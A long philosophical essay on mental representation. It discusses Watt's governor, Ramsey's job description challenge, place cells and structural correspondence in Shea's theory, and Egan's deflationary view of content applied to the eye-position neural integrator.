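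One of van Gelder's reasons for denying that the governor represents speed is that engineers explain it without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. A valve cannot respond directly to the flywheel's speed, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into a position, which a mechanical linkage can use. Anyone explaining the governor to someone who didn't understand it would have to point this out first. On Bechtel's account, a representation carries information about one thing for another thing that uses it. In the governor, the arms carry information about the flywheel for the valve.

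Van Gelder also says that merely correlating with speed would not make the angle a representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account requires a user. But van Gelder doubts that there is even a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind whenever the engine's speed changes, and they keep moving the valve while they lag. Bechtel answers that anyone who thinks an effect can represent its cause should expect delays, and that a late representation may be partly wrong. Following Ruth Millikan, he points out that an alarm designed to detect radiation leaks would represent leaks even if it had only ever given false alarms.

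The objection that van Gelder considers deepest is that the speed and the angle continuously determine each other. The equation of motion gives the effect of speed on the angle, but the angle also affects the speed by way of the valve, so a full description needs a second equation of the form

dω/dt = F(ω, θ, load)

Van Gelder says representation is "just the wrong sort of conceptual tool to apply" to a relationship like the one between the governor and the engine's speed. Bechtel sees no reason why a state cannot represent something and also help to change it. Bechtel seems right. A driver who looks at the speedometer and brakes changes the speed it shows, but the speedometer still represents the car's speed.

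But the valve, unlike the driver, cannot read. The philosopher Anthony Chemero raised a related question when he asked what we gain, once we have the equations, by adding that the arm angle θ represents the engine speed ω. One answer is that the equations leave out the governor's purpose. The equation for the arms is equally true of two balls on a spindle that controls nothing. Adding the equation for the engine lets us predict the speed at which the engine will settle, but not that the governor is there to keep the speed steady. Bechtel's account includes this purpose, but it may not need the word "representation", because we can say that Watt installed the arms to steady the engine without saying that they represent its speed.

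Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. Both start from the idea of standing in for something, but Bechtel requires much less for a state to count as standing in. Their disagreement is also limited, because van Gelder, in a book chapter with Robert Port, allowed that states, trajectories and parameter settings in other dynamical systems can be representations. A system can therefore change continuously, as the governor does, and still have representations. Isaac makes a similar point with the MONIAC, a hydraulic computer in which flowing water modelled an economy. He thinks it is a better model for embodied cognition than the governor, and says people have relied too much on intuition about the governor.

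### Can the arms be wrong?

Suppose the belt from the flywheel to the spindle slips. The spindle slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens even though the engine is already running too fast. The angle of the arms is wrong if it represents the speed of the flywheel, but right if it represents the speed of the spindle, in which case only the belt has failed. Both descriptions are consistent with the equation of motion, because it relates the arms to the spindle and holds just as well when the belt slips.

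To count this as an error, Bechtel has to appeal to what the arms are for. Watt wanted to control the flywheel's speed, so the angle has to match that speed. This makes error possible, but only relative to Watt's purposes, just as a thermometer's errors depend on what people use it for. In a brain, selection or learning would have to take Watt's place, which brings back the disputes about function in the frog example.

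Lag is a less convincing example of error. If an angle of 40° means that the engine is running at 8 rad/s *now*, then the angle is wrong almost whenever the speed is changing, which is when the governor is needed. On Millikan's view, a representation can be wrong that often. But one could equally take the angle to mean that the speed was about 8 rad/s a moment ago, or treat it as an instruction to open the valve by a certain amount. Nothing in how the governor works favours one of these readings over the others.

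Representation also has to run in one direction, which is a problem here because the governor's parts affect each other in a loop. Bechtel quotes a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell, on which X designates Y relative to a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. The valve linkage takes the angle of the arms as input, and its behaviour depends on the speed, so the angle designates the speed. But the arms take the speed as input, and their behaviour depends on how far the valve is open, because the valve affects the speed. By the same definition, then, the speed designates the valve opening. To pick out a single direction, we again have to mention that Watt added the arms to control the valve.

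### The job description challenge

The philosopher William Ramsey has a simpler counterexample to Newell. When his digestion takes a beer as input, what it does depends on what else he has eaten, but nobody thinks the beer designates his earlier meal. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that theories of cognition often call a state a representation when it is no more a representation than the beer is.

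William Ramsey's job description challenge is to explain, in physical or computational terms, how a state functions as a representation. He gives the example of a biologist who calls a structure a pump. If the structure only absorbs a chemical, it is a sponge, whatever the biologist calls it. Similarly, a state that only passes on the effect of one event to another is a causal relay rather than a representation.

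An account of content doesn't meet this challenge. A compass needle points north because it responds to the Earth's magnetic field, and someone could understand this without knowing that travellers use compasses to find their way. The traveller gives the needle its job. A brain has no traveller inside it, so a theory can go wrong in two ways. It can assume an inner reader who already understands representations, or it can describe the job so loosely that almost anything does it. Ramsey thinks that map-like representations avoid both mistakes, but that the inner states in many neural-network and neuroscientific theories are only relays. Such a theory might still be right about how the brain works, even if it is wrong to call one of those states a representation.

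The governor's arm does badly on this test. The engine's speed moves the arm and the arm moves the valve, and this seems to describe the arm's job completely. Bechtel says the valve *uses* the arm's angle, but the valve just moves when a rod pulls it. Ramsey makes much the same complaint about Millikan, whose notion of a consumer Bechtel relies on. He thinks she doesn't make clear what it takes for one part of a system to consume a representation, and he notes that she seems to treat even the flow of adrenaline in a dangerous situation as close to a representation.

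*A role for representations in inflexible behavior* defends counting states as representations even when their only job is to connect a particular input with a particular output. It proposes changing the information a state carries without changing its causal role, then seeing whether the organism does worse. We can try this on the governor by changing the gearing so that the spindle turns twice for every turn of the flywheel. The arms now stand at 61° when the flywheel is turning at only 5 rad/s, but each angle still opens the valve as far as before. The engine will therefore settle at a much lower speed than its owner wants. So the governor's success depends on how the angle relates to the speed, as well as on how it affects the valve.

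But a gun's firing pin, one of Ramsey's examples of a relay, passes the same test. If someone loosens the mechanism so that a knock can release the pin, the pin still strikes the cartridge as before, but the gun can fire when nobody has pulled the trigger. Ramsey can accept that a relay is useful only if the right things set it off.

*Representation Re-construed* tries to exclude firing pins differently, by proposing that scientists attribute representations of this kind only to systems they construe as organisms. This also excludes the governor, and it fits how scientists talk. But a mechanism in an animal that worked exactly like Watt's would then qualify because of how we regard the whole system, rather than because of anything the arm does.

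Ward (2026) proposes that a directive state, one that directs what a system does, is a representation only if it can be decoupled from particular behaviours. If we read the arm angle as directing the valve, it fails this condition, because the linkage ties each angle to one valve opening. The result of the computational governor's calculation could easily meet the condition, because the governor could store it, delay acting on it, or use it for something else.

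### How much of cognition could work this way?

Nobody thinks a steam engine has a mind, so the governor's relevance to the mind depends on how much animal and human behavior works like it. Opponents of representation often cite the baseball outfielder who catches a high ball without computing where it will land. The outfielder can instead rely on how the ball's apparent height changes during its flight.

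Suppose that the ball travels straight towards a fielder who is already standing where it will land. Let v be its horizontal speed and T the total time it spends in the air, and ignore air resistance. At time t its height is ½gt(T − t), and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). If α is the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball, then

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

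So tan α, which is how high the ball would appear on an upright screen in front of the fielder, increases at a steady rate. If the ball will land behind the fielder, its apparent rise speeds up, and if it will land in front, the rise slows down. A fielder who keeps the rise steady, by running backwards in the first case and forwards in the second, will end up where the ball lands. As with the governor, the fielder's movement changes the signal that controls it.

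With this strategy, the fielder doesn't need to represent where the ball will land. The fielder may still represent something else, because some state of the visual system has to respond to whether the ball's rise is speeding up or slowing down. On Bechtel's account, that state is a representation. But the pattern of light that reaches the fielder's eye is apparently one too, since it carries information about the ball's path and the fielder uses it. If patterns of light in the air qualify, Bechtel's account doesn't show that cognition needs *inner* representations, the claim van Gelder denied.

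The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make a more general argument, which they call the hard problem of content. Covariation is neither true nor false, so a naturalistic theory has to explain what makes a state correct or incorrect. According to Rupert (2018), in *Representation and Mental Representation*, they think that no existing theory assigns contents that play the right role, because the states never contribute *as* representations. Rupert notes that this is similar to Ramsey's view. Hutto and Myin conclude that basic perception and action have no content, and that content arises only with language and shared social practices.

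They can allow that a frog's visual system has the function of responding to prey. But they object that failing to perform a function is not the same as being false. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Millikan could reply that hearts, unlike dancing bees, don't produce a range of signals that a rule pairs with states of the world. The two sides mainly disagree about whether having such a rule is enough to turn a failure into a falsehood.

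The best-known reply to the anti-representational position is *Doing without representing?* (1994), which appeared the year before van Gelder's article. In it, Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the position's successes come from a narrow range of problems, in which whatever guides the behaviour is present. The flywheel is always there to push on the arms, and the fielder can keep watching the ball. But someone planning next year's holiday is dealing with something absent, and someone picking out the stolen items in a room is dealing with an abstract property, because stolen things need not share a look, sound or smell. Clark and Toribio called such problems "representation-hungry". The surroundings alone don't supply a signal that could guide the behaviour, so an inner state seems to have to stand in for what is missing.

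This reply limits how far one can generalise from the governor, but it doesn't show that the governor itself represents anything. It also doesn't answer Ramsey's challenge, because an absent cause can have a lasting effect that represents nothing, as when a flywheel keeps turning after the steam is off. Clark and Toribio need the further claim that the planner's inner states work as substitutes for the things they concern, for instance by letting the planner compare two trips without taking either.

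*Representation-hunger reconsidered* rejects this line of argument. It argues that thinking about absent or abstract things requires representations only if more basic cognition does, so pointing to harder tasks cannot settle the debate. This seems too strong, because a theory could explain how someone catches a ball entirely by continuous adjustment and still need representations to explain how the same person plans a journey. More recent opponents of representation try to explain such tasks directly, but so far their most detailed successes are with tasks like catching a ball, in which the relevant object is in view.

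## How a rat's brain could represent a maze by sharing its structure

A rat that has learned where food is can return to it from new starting points. It may not be able to see or smell the food from there, so this looks like one of the problems for which Clark and Toribio thought an animal needs something inside it to stand in for what is absent. Many neuroscientists think rats have an internal map.

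### Place cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from single cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, while rats moved about on a platform. Eight of the 76 cells each fired mainly when the rat was in a particular part of the platform. Neuroscientists now call these place cells. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, shows where 32 place cells fired in a square arena. One was active only when the rat was in the top-right corner, and another when it was halfway down the left-hand side. Together, such cells give a very accurate measure of where the rat is.

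The correlation between a cell's firing and a place is useful to a rat, but it doesn't amount to a map. A rat could learn to pull a lever whenever the cell for the top right of the arena fires, just as it could learn to pull one whenever it smells cheese. It needs only one cell that correlates with one place to do this. The layout of the cells in the hippocampus also doesn't resemble the layout of the arena. Shea speaks of a map because cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. These links could form by simple association, because a rat crossing the arena sets off the cells for neighbouring places in quick succession.

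The links show up when the rat is resting or asleep. The cells then fire in sequences that trace routes through the arena. Some sequences repeat a route the rat has already taken, and others run ahead of it. In a 2013 study, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster let rats search a two-metre square arena with 36 small wells in the floor. One well served as "home" for the day, and a rat had to keep returning to it after finding a reward somewhere less predictable. Before the rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a burst lasting a fraction of a second, tracing a path from the rat's position towards the home well. The path tended to match the one the rat then took, even if the rat had never made that journey. According to Shea, sequences in a 2015 study by Ólafsdóttir and colleagues led to a place where the rats had only seen food.

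A sequence could predict the rat's route without helping to choose it. In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues tested this by interrupting the bursts in which such sequences occur with brief electrical pulses while rats learned to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped track. The rats did worse on runs that required them to remember which arm they had visited last, though their place cells still fired in the usual places.

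### Activating chosen cells

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, switched place cells on instead. Their mice ran along a two-metre track in virtual reality with their heads held still. To earn sugar water, a mouse had to wait three seconds in a reward zone and lick at least three times there. The trial failed if it licked more than ten times elsewhere or ran into the end wall.

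The experimenters imaged about 600 cells per session and found that about 140 of them had a preferred place on the track. On later trials, they used a laser to activate a chosen group of cells as the mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track, before the reward zone. When they activated cells that normally fired in the reward zone, the mice licked more at that point than before, although only about 14 of the chosen cells responded in a typical session. Licking did not increase when they activated cells that normally fired at the start of the track. Activating a larger number of cells with no preferred place did not increase it either, so general excitation of the hippocampus is unlikely to explain the effect.

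The experimenters also activated the cells for the start of the track when the mice were in the middle. The mice then ran past the reward zone on more trials than they did in the sessions where reward-zone cells were activated, as one would expect if they took themselves to be further back than they were. This is evidence against the idea that the reward-zone cells have more to do with licking than with place.

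It is less clear how the laser produced these effects. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) used light to activate cells in the mouse hippocampus that they had tagged as belonging to a memory. Untagged cells changed their firing as well. But the cells kept their preferred places, whereas Robinson and colleagues found that stimulation changed where some cells fired. Pairs of cells that tended to fire together also continued to do so. Jou and colleagues conclude that the network compensates for the stimulation rather than simply taking on the pattern that the light imposes. The licking in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from the response of the whole network and not just from the 14 or so cells. The survival of the links between cells matters most for the idea of a map, because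 a rat that planned its routes with those links would need them to be stable.

### Structural correspondence

The links among place cells are supposed to match the layout of the arena. Shea gives a formal definition of this kind of match. Let V be a relation among vehicles v₁, v₂ and so on, and let H be a relation among things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if and only if some function f assigns a thing to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies the following for every pair of vehicles:

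V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Under this definition, two vehicles stand in the relation V exactly when the things f assigns to them stand in the relation H. Because f can assign the same thing to two vehicles, a brain could have several cells for one place.

Suppose a rat has four place cells, A, B, C and D, linked in a chain. A and B activate each other, as do B and C, and C and D, but no other pair does. The rat lives in a corridor with four places in a row, numbered 1 to 4. V relates cells that activate each other, and H relates places that are next to each other. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair each cell with a different place, and the table shows three of them.

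| Pairing | Places for A and B | Places for B and C | Places for C and D | Preserves adjacency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B2, C3, D4 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | Yes |
| A4, B3, C2, D1 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 1 | Yes |
| A1, B3, C2, D4 | 1 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 4 | No |

Only the first two pairings work. A and D each have just one partner, so they must be paired with the ends of the corridor, and once A has an end, the order of the rest is fixed. Co-activation therefore rules out 22 of the 24 pairings, which makes the correspondence look like a substantial fact about the rat.

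But this depends on choosing co-activation as the relation among the cells. The third pairing failed, but it preserves adjacency if we define a new relation that links A with C, C with B, and B with D. We can do the same for any pairing by stipulating that two cells are related whenever their places are next to each other. If we can choose the relation freely, all 24 pairings preserve adjacency, and they would still do so if we replaced the cells with four pebbles.

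The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that any collection with the right number of things in it has any given structure under some relation. If we know only that the world has a certain structure, we therefore know little more than how many things it contains. Applied to the mind, the objection is that if correspondence were enough for representation, everything would represent everything else with the same number of parts. Shea's example is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which correspond under some mapping to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India, although nobody could have used them to find the way to Delhi.

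A theory of representation by shared structure has to restrict which relations among place cells count, because some relation among the cells will mirror the adjacency of places however cells and places are paired. This is true even though where each cell fires fixes the pairing in advance.

### Exploiting the correspondence

Most defenders of structural representation respond that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds broad agreement on this and quotes a summary by Lee and Calder. On their summary, a structural representation explains what a system does when

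1. the system undertakes some task, such as getting to a particular place,
2. the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles things relevant to the task, and
3. success depends on how closely the component resembles them.

Ramsey's version starts from how people use maps. A driver can work out a route on a road map before setting off because the lines on the map are related to one another as the roads are. In Ramsey's view, an inner structure is a representation if a system uses it in this way, as a model that takes the place of the real thing. This gives the structure a role that we can't describe without mentioning what it stands for.

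Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski made the third condition more precise in 2017. They hold that the correspondence must be a cause of the system's success, so that making the match better or worse would make the system do better or worse. Gładziejewski has also set out stricter requirements. The structure must match its target, guide action, and be able to operate when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect when it is wrong.

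One such intervention would rewire the four cells so that their co-activation forms the chain A–C–B–D, while each cell still fires in its usual place. A rat at place 1 that plans with these links would then treat place 3 as one step away and place 2 as two steps away, so its plans would go wrong. A rat that uses the cells only to tell where it is would do as well as before. If the rewiring made the rat navigate worse, we would know that it had been relying on the relation among the cells and not just on what each cell correlates with.

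None of the experiments above did this. Robinson and colleagues made cells fire in the wrong place, which shows that behaviour depends on which cells are active, but not that it depends on the links between them. Jadhav and colleagues removed the sequences without rearranging them. The evidence that rats use the correspondence is therefore indirect. It consists of sequences that predict where the rat will go, poorer performance when the bursts are interrupted, and computer models showing that a network linked this way could find short routes.

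The requirement excludes the arbitrary relations in Newman's objection. Shea applies it to vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually highest off the ground, followed by leopards and then snakes, and one can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors this order. But a monkey responds to the call it hears without comparing it with the other two, so the relation among them makes no difference to what the monkey does.

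### Shea's theory

Shea makes exploitation part of a general theory of content. The theory's two main parts are the tasks a system performs and the relations between its inner states and the world that help it perform those tasks.

A task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that has a suitable history. More exactly, an outcome F is a task function of a system S if and only if

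1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs, and in a range of different relevant conditions, and
2. either producing F has been systematically stabilised, or someone designed S to produce F.

A system S's production of an outcome F is stabilised if producing F has contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems like S, to S's learning to produce F, or, where S is an organism, to S's own survival. Shea also includes design for completeness, but doesn't treat it as a source of original content, because a designer's intentions already have content. A ball that shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but reaching the bottom isn't a task function, because the ball shakes the same way in all circumstances.

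The history can be short. Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning has created in a swamp, like Davidson's Swampman. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right. At first, neither gets anything right or wrong. After the first monkey has eaten a few grapes, its way of reaching has been reinforced and has helped keep it alive. Getting grapes then becomes a task function for the monkey, so it can now fail at it.

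The other ingredient is an exploitable relation between inner states and the world, such as correlation. A correlation is exploitable only if one state raises the probability of the other throughout some region, or lowers it throughout, for a single reason. Otherwise past success is no guide to new cases. In Shea's example, a shade of green marks harmful bacteria on meat. If a plant toxin happened to produce the same shade, someone who got ill from the meat and then avoided leaves of that colour would be right only by luck.

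A structural correspondence can also be exploitable. Shea requires that

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to the relation V among the vehicles, and
2. the relation H, and the things it relates, matter to the system's task functions.

These conditions exclude the freely chosen relations that caused the problem. A rat's brain is sensitive to which place cells activate which, but not to the cells' colour or to a relation that a philosopher defines by listing pairs of cells.

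On Shea's theory, an inner state represents a condition if its exploitable relation to that condition directly helps explain how the system performs its task functions through an algorithm that its inner states carry out. The relation's role is direct, or "unmediated", if the explanation doesn't have to add a further relation. The frog's signal correlates with small black things, but that correlation explains how frogs got fed only if we add that small black things were usually food. The signal's correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so Shea's theory supports that content, which is closer to Millikan's view than to Neander's. Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't need to identify one part of the system as the consumer. He considers this an advantage in brains, where many areas send signals back and forth.

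Shea uses a toy machine to show how the parts work together. It moves along a line to a charging point, where it stops. One inner state, r, correlates with the machine's position, and another, t, with the charger's position. The machine subtracts r from t to get the remaining distance, δ, and sets its speed in proportion to δ. Recharging has kept the machine going in the past, so we can treat reaching the charger as its task function. If the charger is at 80 cm and r is accurate, δ falls to zero at 80 cm and the machine stops in the right place. If a fault makes r read 10 cm too high, δ falls to zero at 70 cm and the machine stops short. We explain whether the machine reaches the charger by whether r represented its position correctly or misrepresented it.

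In Shea's account, the correlations and correspondences that caused a system's behaviour to become established and robust fix the contents of its representations. Because he identifies those causes by ordinary causal explanation, he avoids the circularity of choosing whatever contents make the behaviour look most successful and then using those contents to explain its success. He offers sufficient conditions for content in the kind of unconscious processing that cognitive scientists study, and leaves open whether beliefs or conscious states get their content in some other way.

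### What the place cells represent

Getting back to the food meets both conditions on a task function. The rat can do it from many starting points and by many routes, and finding food there has reinforced the behaviour and helped keep the rat alive. While the rat is moving, each place cell represents a place, because its correlation with that place helps explain how the rat finds its way. These correlations also determine which cells represent which end of the corridor. Co-activation alone could not, because it fits the pairing A1, B2, C3, D4 and its reverse equally well.

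Shea's account of the links between cells assumes that, before the rat moves, several sequences of cell activity run from the cell for its present position to the cell for the food, and that the rat follows the route whose sequence finishes first. He thinks the search probably spreads across all the cells at once. If the rat chooses routes this way, it takes short ones because cells that activate each other correspond to places that are close together. The co-activation of two cells then represents that their places are near each other. If two cells activate each other although their places are far apart, the rat may choose a long route because it has misrepresented the distance.

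The match between co-activation and distance doesn't have to be exact. If the light happened to fade evenly across the arena, co-activation might correspond even more closely to differences in brightness between places. Co-activation would still represent distance, because differences in brightness could explain the rat's success only through their connection with distance. As a rough test, Shea suggests asking which correspondence would most improve the rat's chances of success if it became more accurate.

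However, Shea's test may not favour straight-line distance. Suppose a thin wall separates two places in a maze. A rat never walks straight from one to the other, so the cells for those places may never become linked. The missing link is an error if links represent how close places are in space, but correct if they represent how far the rat must travel. Shea describes the content as spatial proximity, and in an open arena the two distances are the same. In a maze, a rat that needs a short route benefits more from accuracy about travelling distance, so his own theory seems to support that reading.

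### Maps and detectors

Ramsey accepts maps as representations but dismisses detectors as relays. Alex Morgan argued in 2014 that there is no real distinction between the two. Watt's governor illustrates the problem. The faster the engine turns, the higher the governor's arms settle, so the order of their heights mirrors the order of the engine's speeds. The arms guide the valve, and the governor would fail if their heights stopped matching the speeds. A detector with a range of states thus seems to do everything a structural representation is supposed to do.

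Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro conclude that the difference is one of degree. They also deny that structure is better than correlation at giving a state a determinate content. The four cells partly support this, since it took a correlation to decide between the two pairings that preserved adjacency. Marco Facchin draws a more damaging conclusion. He argues that some detectors meet every item on Gładziejewski's strict list. If detectors are mere relays, he says, then meeting the list doesn't make something a representation, and structural representations fail the job description challenge too. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, by contrast, treats all mental representation as structural, on the grounds that this gives a more unified account of the mind.

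The governor doesn't meet Shea's conditions because it isn't sensitive to the relation between arm positions. Its valve responds to one position at a time, and nothing in the governor compares two. Likewise, different honeybee dances stand for different directions in a systematic way, but a bee deciding where to fly follows one dance and doesn't relate it to another. Shea calls such signals organised, and reserves "structural representation" for cases in which the system uses a relation among several representations on a single occasion, as a rat does if it activates a sequence of cells to choose a route.

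The imagined rewiring shows the same difference. We could change the links among the rat's cells while each cell still correlated with the same place. We can't do this with the governor, because geometry fixes the order of the arm positions. We could spoil the match only by changing which position goes with which speed, and then the correlation would be enough to explain why the governor fails.

Shea discusses a driverless car, invented by the philosopher Robert Cummins, that steers by a pin running along a slot in a card. The car's wheels move the pin as they turn, and where the slot bends to the right, the car turns right. If the bends match those of the track, the car gets round without touching the sides. It has to start in the right place, but after that it uses distances on the card to keep track of distances on the ground, so Shea counts it as exploiting a structural correspondence.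 If a sensor instead constantly detected where the car was and moved the pin accordingly, the card and the steering would be the same, but the car would no longer be exploiting the correspondence between the two sets of distances.

Facchin could answer that the car with the card is a chain of causes like any other, since the wheels move the pin and the pin turns the wheels, and that a rat's brain is too, since one cell excites the next. This seems right, but the objection would count against any physical account of representation, including one that began with a driver reading a map. A better question is whether the relation among the states explains anything that their separate correlations don't. Shea gives a case where it does. If a new cell joined the network without ever responding to a place directly, its links to the other cells could still give it a position on the map, and the rat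 could use it in planning.

The dispute matters more to Ramsey than to Shea. Ramsey needs maps to be different in kind from detectors, because otherwise his reason for rejecting detectors also counts against maps. Shea says that the most obvious representations can operate without immediate input from their surroundings, but that the same kind of explanation applies to simpler cases. A detector can therefore represent something by correlation alone, if the correlation helps explain how the system performs a task. This might even apply to the governor, though its content would come from Watt's design, and it is doubtful whether a rod pulling a valve carries out an algorithm.

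Morgan also objects that structural representations occur in things without minds, such as plants. A plant's daily clock keeps running in constant darkness, and its stages still match those of the day outside. If a plant can have states of this kind, having them is not enough for having a mind. But a theory of representation doesn't have to explain what makes something a mind, and Shea's is not meant to.

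## Whether the brain's eye-position circuit has content of its own

On Shea's theory, a rat's place cells represent places whether or not a neuroscientist finds it useful to say so. The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees. She thinks brains contain real structures that function as representations, but that what these structures are about depends partly on the explainer's purposes. A circuit that holds the eyes still is a good test of her view because its function and mathematical description are both simple.

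### A running total

When you read, your eyes jump from word to word and stay still between jumps. The tissue around an eye pulls it back towards the centre, so the muscles have to keep pulling to hold it to one side. But the command for a jump is only a brief burst of firing, whose strength corresponds to how fast the eye should move. A circuit in the brainstem turns these bursts into steady firing. It adds each velocity signal to the total so far, and the total determines how hard the muscles pull. Physiologists call the circuit the neural integrator because adding up velocity over time is integration.

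A signal for 100° per second that lasts 0.1 s adds 100 × 0.1 = 10° to the total. If an equally strong signal for the opposite direction then lasts 0.05 s, the total falls to 5°.

The activity of a single cell fades quickly, but the cells in the circuit can keep one another going by mutual excitation. In a simple model of this, E is the position that the circuit's firing would hold, v is the velocity signal, and

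dE/dt = v − E/τ, where τ = τ₀/(1 − w)

Here τ₀ is the time constant with which activity would fade without feedback, and w is the share of the fading activity that feedback replaces. If τ₀ is 0.1 s and w is 0.995, the circuit leaks with a time constant τ of 20 s, which is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. After a 10° movement, the signal falls to 10e^(−1/20), or about 9.5°, after 1 s and to about 3.7° after 20 s. The feedback has to be very precise. If it replaced only 95% of the fading activity, τ would be 2 s and the signal would fall to about 6.1° in the first second.

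### Is the drift a mistake?

Suppose someone makes the 10° movement in the dark, where they can't use vision to correct the drift. After one second the signal has fallen to 9.5°, and because the signal controls the muscles, the eye has drifted back to about 9.5° too. If the signal represents where the eye is now, it is still correct. If it represents the total of the movements commanded so far, it is wrong by half a degree. If it is an instruction to hold the eye in a certain position, the muscles have carried it out, though the instruction has changed since the movement ended.

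"Malfunction" doesn't seem the right word either. A circuit that loses half a degree in a second may be doing its job well enough, just as a healthy heart need not empty completely at each beat. But if damage roughly halved the feedback, so that w was 0.5 and τ was 0.2 s, the eye would be back within a tenth of a degree of the centre after one second. The circuit would clearly be malfunctioning, though its firing might still match the eye's position. So a malfunction need not be a misrepresentation, and we can't tell whether the ordinary drift is a misrepresentation until we know what the firing represents.

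### Egan's theory and gloss

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, assigns two kinds of content to a circuit like this one. Its mathematical content is the numbers its inputs and outputs stand for when we describe it as computing a function, here an integral. Its cognitive content is what we ordinarily mean by content, such as the position of the eye. What she calls the theory proper includes the mathematical content, the structures in the circuit, the processes that change them, and general facts about the circuit's normal surroundings. Cognitive content belongs to an "intentional gloss", an informal description that connects the theory with the ability we wanted to explain.

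One of Egan's reasons is that the mathematical description would still be true if the circuit were somewhere else. An animal could use the same kind of integrator to add up its walking speed and track how far it had gone. She compares the brain's control of reaching, which scientists have modelled as subtracting one vector from another, with a mariner who subtracts vectors to plot a course to buried treasure. Recognising the same function in both cases lets us apply what we already know about how to compute it.

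Another reason is that natural relations between a state and the world don't pick out a single content. The eye circuit's firing correlates with the velocity signals that preceded it, with the pull of the muscles and with the angle of the eye. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* gives the example of a frog. A scientist who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably say that its brain represents a fly, while one who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer to say that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. Egan thinks neither is wrong, but she doesn't allow just any interpretation. A scientist couldn't say that the eye circuit represents share prices, for example, unless its states were causally connected to the market.

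Egan also imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states correlate with the edges of objects on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, which helps creatures there see their surroundings. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that covers both edges and shadows. Readers on Earth dislike the book because it now needs an appendix to explain how they see edges. Both editions describe the same mechanism, and the author has changed only how easily readers can connect it with what they want to understand.

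Egan rejects what she calls Hyper Representationalism, the view that a state has its content essentially and that some natural relation fixes that content. She also rejects Noam Chomsky's view that the inner states in theories of vision or language are not representations *of* anything. She thinks Chomsky is right to distinguish a theory from its informal presentation but underestimates what the presentation is for. People want to know how they see or keep their eyes on a word, and a purely mathematical account doesn't make clear that it has answered those questions.

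Egan restated the position in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. Her precis of the book on the *Brains Blog* lists three claims: calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about; the same state could have had another content or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose. She adds that facts about the normal environment, such as which inner states correlate with which outer conditions, are enough to explain an organism's success without mentioning content. For the eye circuit, the relevant fact is that stronger firing holds the eye further from the centre.

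Egan allows for misrepresentation in both the theory and the gloss. If we describe the circuit as computing an exact integral, it misrepresents the value of the function, because after one second it is in the state that stands for 9.5 instead of the one that stands for 10. But we could also describe it as computing a leaky integral, and then its output is exactly right. Whether it also misrepresents something about the eye depends on the task we are explaining. A half-degree drift may matter if someone is trying to keep looking at a remembered spot, but not if they are only looking roughly to the right.

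### Shagrir on mirroring and computation

The philosopher Oron Shagrir argued in 2012 that the circuit has a structural correspondence with the eye, since relations among its states mirror relations among eye positions. The states for 10° and 20° differ twice as much as the states for 10° and 15°, just as the positions do. The correspondence also covers change, because the circuit's steady firing is the integral of the velocity signals in the same way that the eye's position is the integral of its velocity. This explains why the eyes need a circuit that integrates.

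Eye position has a larger part in this explanation than the word "gloss" suggests. But Egan can accept the correspondence between the circuit's states and eye positions, and count it among the facts about the circuit's normal surroundings. The correspondence isn't enough to make the circuit represent eye positions, just as it wasn't enough for the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, because the circuit's states correspond equally well to the water levels in a straight-sided tank. The states are connected with eyes because they move eyes. The correspondence also doesn't settle whether the drift is an error, because the leak turns signals of 10° and 20° into 9.5° and 19°, and the second is still twice the first.

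Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a different problem for the 2025 book. His example is an electrical gate whose output is high if at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if a high voltage means "true", but AND if a low voltage does, because its output is then true only when both inputs are. Shagrir imagines the gate connecting touch sensors to an arm in two ways, so that OR explains the arm's movements in one arrangement and AND in the other. The gate is the same in both, so something outside it must determine which function it computes. He proposes that the function depends on what the voltages represent, such as pressure on one side of the hand. If he is right, Egan can't treat the computation as real while treating what the voltages represent as a gloss.

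Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, answers that the two arrangements differ causally. The gate receives different voltages in them, and its structure determines how it responds to each. These facts may make it natural to say that the voltages represent pressure, but they are not facts about representation.

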